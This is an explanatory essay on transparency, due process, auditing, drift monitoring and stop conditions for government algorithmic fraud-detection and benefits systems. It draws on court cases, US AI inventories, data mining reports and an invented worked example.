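In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over cuts to the Medicaid budgets that paid for their care. A formula calculated each budget from an assessment of the person's needs. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to reveal it until a federal judge ordered it to. The claimants' experts then found that the state had discarded most of its records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the court ruled that setting budgets this way violated due process. The same year, in *Michael T. v. Bowling*, a federal judge in West Virginia temporarily blocked similar cuts that relied on a contractor's secret formula.

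These cases were about how much care people would get, not fraud, so a court might let an agency keep more of a fraud model secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), where more was at stake, Wisconsin's supreme court let a judge consider a secret risk score when sentencing a defendant who could not check how the software weighed its inputs.

### Explanations compared with evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that being told the reason for a decision does little for people who can't check that reason. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, covering jobs, credit, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms, and recorded how much evidence about the system each challenger had obtained.

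| Evidence the challenger obtained | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the finished cases, challengers with some evidence succeeded 93 per cent of the time, while those with none succeeded 9 per cent of the time. The one success without evidence came in 2021, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

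Stewart accepts that the gap doesn't show what evidence would do for an ordinary claimant. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases. In doubtful cases, he also recorded partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have better cases anyway. He coded every case himself, and his tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases that lacked evidence. The study is best read as a description of how people win. The Idaho case fits that description because the claimants' experts could expose the formula's faults only after they had seen it.

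Stewart wants people to be able to test a system by changing details of their own case, up to 50 times, to see whether the result changes. For fraud detection, he would allow this only through a licensed representative and after a delay, because direct access would show fraudsters how to avoid a flag.

### How much secrecy fraud detection needs

Agencies often reply that publishing their criteria would help fraudsters, and for some criteria they are right. If an agency announced that it checks every claim above $5,000, fraudsters would soon file false claims for $4,900. A fraudster who learns that a model counts a recent address as a sign of fraud can use an old one.

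Other criteria are safe to publish because the claimant doesn't control the facts they rely on. Knowing that the agency compares claims with employers' wage reports doesn't let anyone change the reports, and it may deter some people from lying.

Secrecy also hides the criteria for a flag more effectively from honest claimants than from organised groups. A group that files many claims can see which ones get through. By halving the range each time, it could find a threshold between $0 and $10,000 to within $100 using seven test claims, though each test would risk exposing the group. Someone with one claim and a vague letter cannot find the threshold this way. An agency can make testing harder by changing its thresholds and checking some claims at random.

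How much the person needs to know depends on what the agency relies on. If it has verified the flag against a payslip, for example, the claimant can dispute the payslip without knowing what weight the model gave it. But if the agency acts on the score itself, the evidence is secret and the claimant cannot contest it. An agency that wants to keep its model secret therefore has good reason to verify flags properly.

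This suggests a division by audience:

| Who should know | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The search's purpose, its data sources, how often its flags are right, and the results by group | The public can judge the search, and fraudsters learn little from it |
| The person | The facts held about them, the source of each, and which of them led to the flag | They can correct mistakes |
| A court, regulator or auditor | Thresholds, weights and any code that reveals them | Someone independent can look for faults and discrimination |

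The middle row carries some risk, because a fraud ring could collect the letters it receives and work out what triggers a flag. An agency could give the reason only after it has stopped the doubtful payment, or withhold it briefly during a criminal investigation. The agency shouldn't make a final decision against someone who hasn't yet been told the reason.

### Spain's BOSCO case

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on electricity, and software called BOSCO checks whether applicants qualify. Civio, a foundation that monitors public authorities, built its own online calculator for the discount. Valdivia (2022) writes that some people whom the calculator found eligible reported being refused. The article discloses that Valdivia was Civio's lawyer.

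In 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency council allowed Civio to have the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed. They accepted a government expert's evidence that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach connected tax and social security databases. The second court added that people could still challenge any unlawful refusal, regardless of the software used.

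In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, reversed those decisions. Civio (2025) reports the court's reasoning, though it won the case and is not a neutral source. BOSCO made decisions automatically and gave applicants no reasons, and one error in it could wrongly deny the discount to thousands of people. The government had described the dangers of disclosure only in general terms. The judges accepted that publishing code can create security risks, but thought that designers could generally foresee them and that outsiders examining the code might find weaknesses sooner. They required officials and courts to weigh the specific risks in each case.

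The ruling moves code for eligibility rules from the bottom row of the table to the top. That makes sense for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public law. Reading the code doesn't change whether a household qualifies, and it shows only whether programmers copied the law correctly. A fraud model contains choices, such as its weights, that aren't published in any law, and some of them stop working once fraudsters know them. An agency could still keep those weights secret under the Spanish approach, but it would have to show what harm disclosure would do. Civio had offered to accept only the part of the code that made the decision, and a court could order a similar compromise for a fraud model.

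### Why appeals can't replace checking first

If an agency acts on unchecked flags and relies on appeals to correct its mistakes, it corrects them only for the people who appeal. Suppose it ended all 57,500 flagged benefits in the running example. If a quarter of the 49,500 people with correct claims appealed and won, 12,375 would get their money back and 37,125 would not. The quarter is invented, but people are unlikely to appeal if they are ill, can't follow the letter or assume the computer is right.

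A successful appeal may also change nothing for anyone else. Members of an Australian tribunal rejected Robodebt's averaged debts in individual cases from 2017, but the department kept issuing them to other people until late 2019.

Even people who win lose time. US tax refunds show how much, as long as two groups stay separate:

| | Returns stopped by identity-theft filters | Identity-theft victims' cases |
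|---|---|---|
| What has happened | The IRS suspects that someone other than the named taxpayer filed | A thief has filed in the taxpayer's name |
| Number | 2.6 million in the 2026 filing season | More than 500,000 pending at the end of the season |
| Usual time to resolve | Several months, as of 2025 | About 20 months |

The 2.6 million comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The IRS stopped another 896,000 returns on suspicion of other fraud. Suspected fraud accounted for a minority of the 14.2 million returns it suspended; most had errors or details that didn't match. Across all causes, about 1.1 million people received their refunds late, after an average wait of 5.5 weeks. That count covers only returns filed by April 30 and leaves out anyone still waiting. For 2025, Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season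 challenges at IRS* gives 3.6 million late refunds, with average waits of 7 weeks for electronic returns and 14 for paper ones.

People whose tax returns are stopped by an identity-theft filter can call a dedicated phone line. It received 2.4 million calls during the filing season, and staff answered 19 per cent of them. Some people called repeatedly and others could use the website, so this doesn't mean that four in five people failed to get help. But if the filters were wrong as often as in 2024, about 1.35 million of the stopped returns were legitimate, and staff answered only 459,000 calls.

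The number of victims' cases has grown. There were 387,000 a year earlier, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues MidYear Report to Congress*, which also reports that 69 per cent of those affected in fiscal 2023 had incomes at or below two and a half times the poverty level. Borrowing the average refund of $3,275 at 30 per cent a year would cost such a family about $104 in interest over 5.5 weeks and $1,640 over 20 months.

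These long waits partly support the IRS's argument that an identity check burdens honest taxpayers less than a thief's return does. The argument holds only while the check stays short, and the check won't stay short if the people who need it can't reach anyone.

### Who should have to prove what

When an agency wants to stop, cut or reclaim a payment it has already approved, it should have to prove the facts. It has the power to demand wage and bank records, and it chose to run a search whose flags are mostly wrong. If the burden of proof falls on the claimant, she may have to prove that something never happened, such as that she never held a particular job. Robodebt put that burden on recipients, some of whom ended up with debts they didn't owe.

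An unanswered letter is weak evidence that a claim is wrong. In the running example, the odds that a flagged claim is wrong are 16 to 99. Suppose 60 per cent of people with wrong claims ignore the agency's letter, as do 30 per cent of people with correct claims. An unanswered letter then doubles the odds to 32 to 99, a probability of 24 per cent. If the agency must show that a claim is more likely wrong than right, a flag and an unanswered letter together fall well short.

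Some facts, such as cash earnings or who lives in a house, are known mainly to the claimant, so she should have to answer specific questions and hand over papers she has. The agency should collect what it can get from employers, banks and other offices. New applicants normally have to show that they qualify, but an agency that refuses someone because of a flag should prove that the flagged problem is real.

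Identity is the clearest case for putting the burden of proof on the person, since an honest taxpayer can usually prove who they are in minutes. The agency then has to provide a working way to do this, and the person's deadline shouldn't include days when nobody answered the phone.

Stewart proposes that if an organisation hasn't kept the version of the system it used, the presumption should favour the person. A benefits agency could apply the same rule to its records. If it can't produce the wage report behind a flag, it should drop that allegation.

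## Document the search, monitor it and know when to stop it

A stored wage report lets a claimant contest a single flag, but an auditor also needs counts to check whether an agency followed the rule over a whole year. The agency has to start collecting these counts before it issues the first flag, because staff can rarely work out afterwards which version of a model flagged which claim.

### One year of records

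This table covers an invented year of the million-claims search. Each quarter, a second team rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen flags without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

| Record | Entry for the year |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose claims for an employee to check |
| Data sources | The agency's claim files and the state wage database |
| Model version | 3 until June 30, 4 from July 1 |
| Threshold | 0.60 all year |
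| Claims searched | 1,000,000 |
| Flags issued | 57,500 |
| Overrides (flags that reviewers rejected) | 47,500 |
| Flags upheld | 10,000 |
| Verified outcomes | 556 wrong claims among 4,000 rechecked flags |
| Adverse actions after a flag | 11,500 benefits stopped or cut |
| Successful appeals | 900 out of 1,200 |

Reviewers upheld 10,000 flags, but the agency stopped or cut 11,500 benefits. Unless some of those cases began the year before, the agency broke the rule and at least 1,500 people lost money without a reviewer upholding the flag against them. This could happen if software ends benefits when a letter goes unanswered. If every flag has a number that stays with the case, the auditor can pull those 1,500 files and find out what happened.

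The rechecks gave a precision of 13.9 per cent, so about 8,000 of the year's flags were correct. Reviewers wrongly upheld at least about 2,000 flags, and at least about 3,500 of the 11,500 adverse actions were against people whose claims were correct. Appeals reversed 900 actions, so the agency still owes money to about 2,600 people.

Anyone monitoring only the override rate would have missed all this, because reviewers rejected 83 per cent of flags, close to the 86 per cent that perfect reviewers would reject.

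### What the public gets to see

Outsiders rarely see counts like these. US agencies publish several kinds of document about their searches, but they aren't required to include most of the figures an auditor would use. This table compares the records above with the requirements of the 2007 data mining Act, as listed by EPIC (2025), and with the questions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which sets the format for agencies' AI inventories.

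| Record | Data mining report | AI inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Required | Required |
| Data sources | Thorough description | Data used to train or test the model |
| Model version | Not listed | Start date only |
| Threshold | Basis for treating a pattern as a sign of crime | Not listed |
| Flags and overrides | Not listed | Not listed |
| Verified outcomes | An assessment of efficacy, with no set figures | Whether the agency tested before launch |
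| Adverse actions | Description of actions affecting people's rights | Potential impacts only |
| Appeals | Redress procedures | Whether a process exists |

Most of the inventory's questions about safeguards are multiple choice. An agency can truthfully answer that it has an appeal process even if nobody has ever won an appeal.

Agencies are supposed to write privacy impact assessments before a system handles personal data. They can expose a bad plan, but they describe what an agency intends to do and contain no results. EPIC says agencies often write them afterward, don't have to update them every year, and sometimes skip them. According to EPIC, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran one surveillance program for almost 20 years without an assessment.

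UK government departments publish records of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form that covers a tool's purpose, its data and how staff use its output. The government made the standard mandatory for departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Departments can withhold details that would help fraudsters, but DWP's analysis of its advances model is evidence that a department can still publish useful results about a fraud search.

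### The 2007 Act in practice

EPIC read 29 data mining reports, most of them from DHS and ODNI. Its main complaint is that agencies face no consequences for failing to report. DHS reported regularly until 2020 and then stopped. It published a joint report for 2020 and 2021, dated August 2022, only after EPIC filed a freedom of information request in June 2023. By November 2025 it had published nothing for later years. The FBI told EPIC that it had found no such reports, and the Drug Enforcement Administration refused to confirm or deny that any existed.

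The Act also lets agencies send sensitive material to Congress confidentially, without telling the public that they have done so. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an agency that reports in secret from one that ignores the law.

EPIC's third objection is that the Act's definition leaves out searches that start from a named person. EPIC wants the Act to cover these searches when they intrude on privacy without enough evidence for a warrant, but it accepts that reporting every such search would be a heavy burden and could expose investigations.

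The published reports often contain little detail. ODNI's 2018 report repeated a program description from the year before, including a typing error. DHS wrote only two sentences about how well one investigative tool worked, and called it "helpful".

The Treasury Department's report for fiscal 2025 is much better than that, because it at least gives the number of leads from the refund filter and a projected accuracy. But it doesn't give the number of false flags, so readers have to look for that in TIGTA's audit.

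ODNI gives no error rates in its report on 2024, which came out in January 2026. It does disclose that it sent Congress a classified annex about data work at its counterintelligence center, which is part of what EPIC asks for. It also says its counterterrorism analysts may carry out "pattern-based assessment" under certain safeguards, but maintains that none of its work is data mining under the Act.

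EPIC, which campaigns against government surveillance, wants Congress to broaden the definition, require a public notice whenever an agency reports confidentially, and add a penalty, such as restricting a program's funds. Its evidence of missing reports is much stronger than its claim that mining data to predict crime "does not work." That claim is too broad, because the IRS confirms many thefts among the returns its filters select.

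Christopher Marcum, a White House data official under President Biden, doubts that amending the Act would be enough. In *Government data mining has gone too far*, he told CyberScoop that the Act hadn't "had any measurable effect" on the risks of combining datasets, and that only comprehensive privacy legislation could limit the practice. He is probably right that reports alone won't restrain an agency, but they can let outsiders catch a doubtful figure, as with the Treasury's 98 per cent. Requiring a table of counts would help more with this than requiring longer descriptions.

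### What agencies had published by April 2026

OMB told agencies to publish their AI inventories by January 28, 2026, and to update them for the April 3 deadline. By that deadline, agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver and stop using any high-impact AI that didn't meet the minimum practices, unless a waiver covered it. Agencies may withhold an inventory entry where the law allows it, but not to conceal a violation or avoid embarrassment. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories.

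Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across the government, 445 of them high-impact. Nearly half of the high-impact uses are at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they weren't. Many said this was because the output wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

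For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Position shortly after April 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered all nine safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
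| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
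| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an updated inventory |

The agencies in the last row include those that screen travellers and look for Medicare fraud, so some of the most consequential searches had the least current public information.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't classify the tool as high-impact. The shortage of waivers doesn't prove that agencies were complying, because officials can also remove all seven practices at once by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Waivers, by contrast, have to be renewed every year. An auditor should therefore read the reclassifications before the waivers.

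### Homeland Security's inventory

DHS published its 2025 inventory of AI uses in January 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS classified 51 of the active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not".

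One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from warrants and criminal records for ICE's deportation officers. DHS argued that the tool produces only standardised addresses and that these aren't a principal basis for any significant action. But an address can determine whose home officers visit, so DHS should at least explain what else officers check before they go.

DHS posted an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries for its high-impact tools, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that make the department harder to check:

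- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had already completed.
- ICE moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted those safeguard entries too.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had described it as not yet deployed.

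DHS also downgraded a visa database, but handled it better by explaining that officers use the database as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions. Unlike a blank entry, this gives readers a reason they can dispute.

DHS's inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had initially omitted 66 AI uses from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW. For comparison, DHS (2024) had listed 158 active uses two months earlier. The inspector general also found it unclear whether the department had to carry out privacy compliance reviews for AI that could affect people's rights. DHS agreed with the findings (Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025)).

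GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found the opposite mistake in an earlier DHS inventory, concluding that one of the two cybersecurity tools listed wasn't AI. Like a fraud search, an inventory can therefore include things it shouldn't and miss things it should include. An auditor should test it in the same way, by checking some of the systems it lists and some it doesn't.

### Watch for drift

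A search that worked at launch can get worse without anyone changing it. Engineers call this drift. The invented agency's 4,000 rechecks give an overall precision of 13.9 per cent, but the quarterly figures reveal a problem:

| Quarter | Model version | Wrong claims per 1,000 rechecked flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 3 | 181 | 18.1% |
| April–June | 3 | 174 | 17.4% |
| July–September | 4 | 111 | 11.1% |
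| October–December | 4 | 90 | 9.0% |

Precision fell when version 4 went live, so the new model seems the likely cause. Engineers can test this by running version 3 on the same recent claims and having staff check a sample of its flags. If version 3's precision is now just as low, the claims have changed.

Precision may fall because fraudsters have adapted, for example by using old bank accounts instead of new ones. Their claims then go unflagged, so the number of fraudulent claims the search misses rises. Precision also falls if there is less fraud, but then the number of missed claims falls too. The agency can tell which has happened only if it keeps checking a random sample of unflagged claims as well as flagged ones.

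A change in the law can have a similar effect. Suppose the legislature raises a benefit's savings limit from $2,000 to $3,000. Someone with $2,500 is now within the limit, but a model trained on old cases will keep flagging people like her. Engineers should relabel the old cases under the new rule and retrain the model before the change takes effect.

Random checks take weeks, so the agency also needs faster signals. Every day, it can count the flags and the records that arrive with a blank or zero where a wage should be. A sudden jump often means that a data feed has failed, as happened with the child welfare scores in Allegheny County. These counts take almost no work, but they can't show whether the flags are right.

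#### Old flags in new uses

Flags can also cause harm long after the search that produced them. Suppose the agency keeps all 57,500 flags, and next year its engineers add "previously flagged" as a feature in the model. Most of the people with that feature had correct claims. The model may flag them again just because it wrongly flagged them last year, and each new flag makes their history look worse.

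Another office, such as a police force or immigration office, may also ask for the list. A precision of 13.9 per cent measures how often the flagged claims are wrong, not whether the claimants are likely to commit other crimes or break immigration rules. The other office would therefore not know how often the flags were right for its own purpose.

The agency should record the outcome beside every flag, log every transfer, and delete flags that reviewers have cleared once it no longer needs them for audits or appeals. It should treat a new use as a new search, with its own legal basis and test.

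### When to stop

An agency should write its stop conditions before launch, when nobody can yet point to savings as a reason to keep the search running. The limits here are examples, and an agency would have to choose its own.

| Warning sign | Illustrative limit | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Low precision | Below a step's break-even bar for two quarters in a row | That step |
| Adverse action without independent evidence | One confirmed case | All adverse actions that follow from flags, until staff find the cause |
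| Unequal mistakes | One group's false-flag rate above 1.5 times another's for two quarters | Burdensome checks, until engineers fix or justify the gap |
| Unusual number of flags | 25 per cent above or below the same month last year | Letters about new flags, until someone explains the change |
| No monitoring | No random checks completed in a quarter | Everything except checks against records the agency already holds |

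Suppose the invented agency asks every flagged claimant for bank statements. If a request prevents a $1,000 loss on a wrong claim and does $150 of harm to someone with a correct one, the requests break even at a precision of 150 / 1,150, or 13 per cent. Precision was below that in each of the last two quarters, so the agency would stop the requests in January. It could keep comparing flagged claims with its own files, because a $20 check breaks even at about 2 per cent. Switching off the whole search would be a mistake, since it picked out about 1,300 wrong claims even in its worst quarter.

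The two-quarter rule reduces the risk of stopping the search because of a chance result. With 1,000 rechecks, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true figure for July to September could have been just above 13 per cent. But waiting another quarter meant sending unjustified requests to about 13,000 more people with correct claims. If the agency had rechecked 4,000 flags that quarter, the margin would have been about 1 point and the agency could have stopped the search in October. At half an hour each, the extra 3,000 rechecks would have taken 1,500 hours, slightly less than one employee works in a year.

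Someone outside the fraud team should be able to stop a step without permission, because the team's managers usually have savings targets to meet. Restarting a step should be harder than stopping it and should require a new test. The agency also has to review earlier cases. If version 4 had a fault, for example, the records should identify everyone it flagged, including people who never appealed.

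### A program that Homeland Security shut down

DHS spent $42 million on ADVISE, a data mining program meant to find links and patterns in very large collections of records, before ending it in 2007. According to EPIC, the shutdown came after the discovery that DHS had tested ADVISE on personal data without completing the legally required privacy impact assessment.

Development of ADVISE had begun in 2003. GAO recommended in February 2007 that DHS carry out the assessment immediately, and the press reported that September that the program had ended. Nobody had to prove that ADVISE picked out the wrong people. A missing document is much easier to prove than a high error rate, which is a good reason to include simple conditions, such as a missed round of random checks, among the grounds for stopping a search.

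ICE's "Hurricane Score" was in use for much longer. The tool rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while immigration officials processed their cases. According to FedScoop, ICE began using it in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. ICE published no reason, whereas Amsterdam could explain why it dropped its welfare model. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score hadn't helped officers as intended, but ICE may equally have been unable to meet OMB's requirements or have found a replacement.

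OMB requires an agency to list a retired AI use in only one more inventory. Anyone who wants to study the Hurricane Score should save its entry before DHS removes it.
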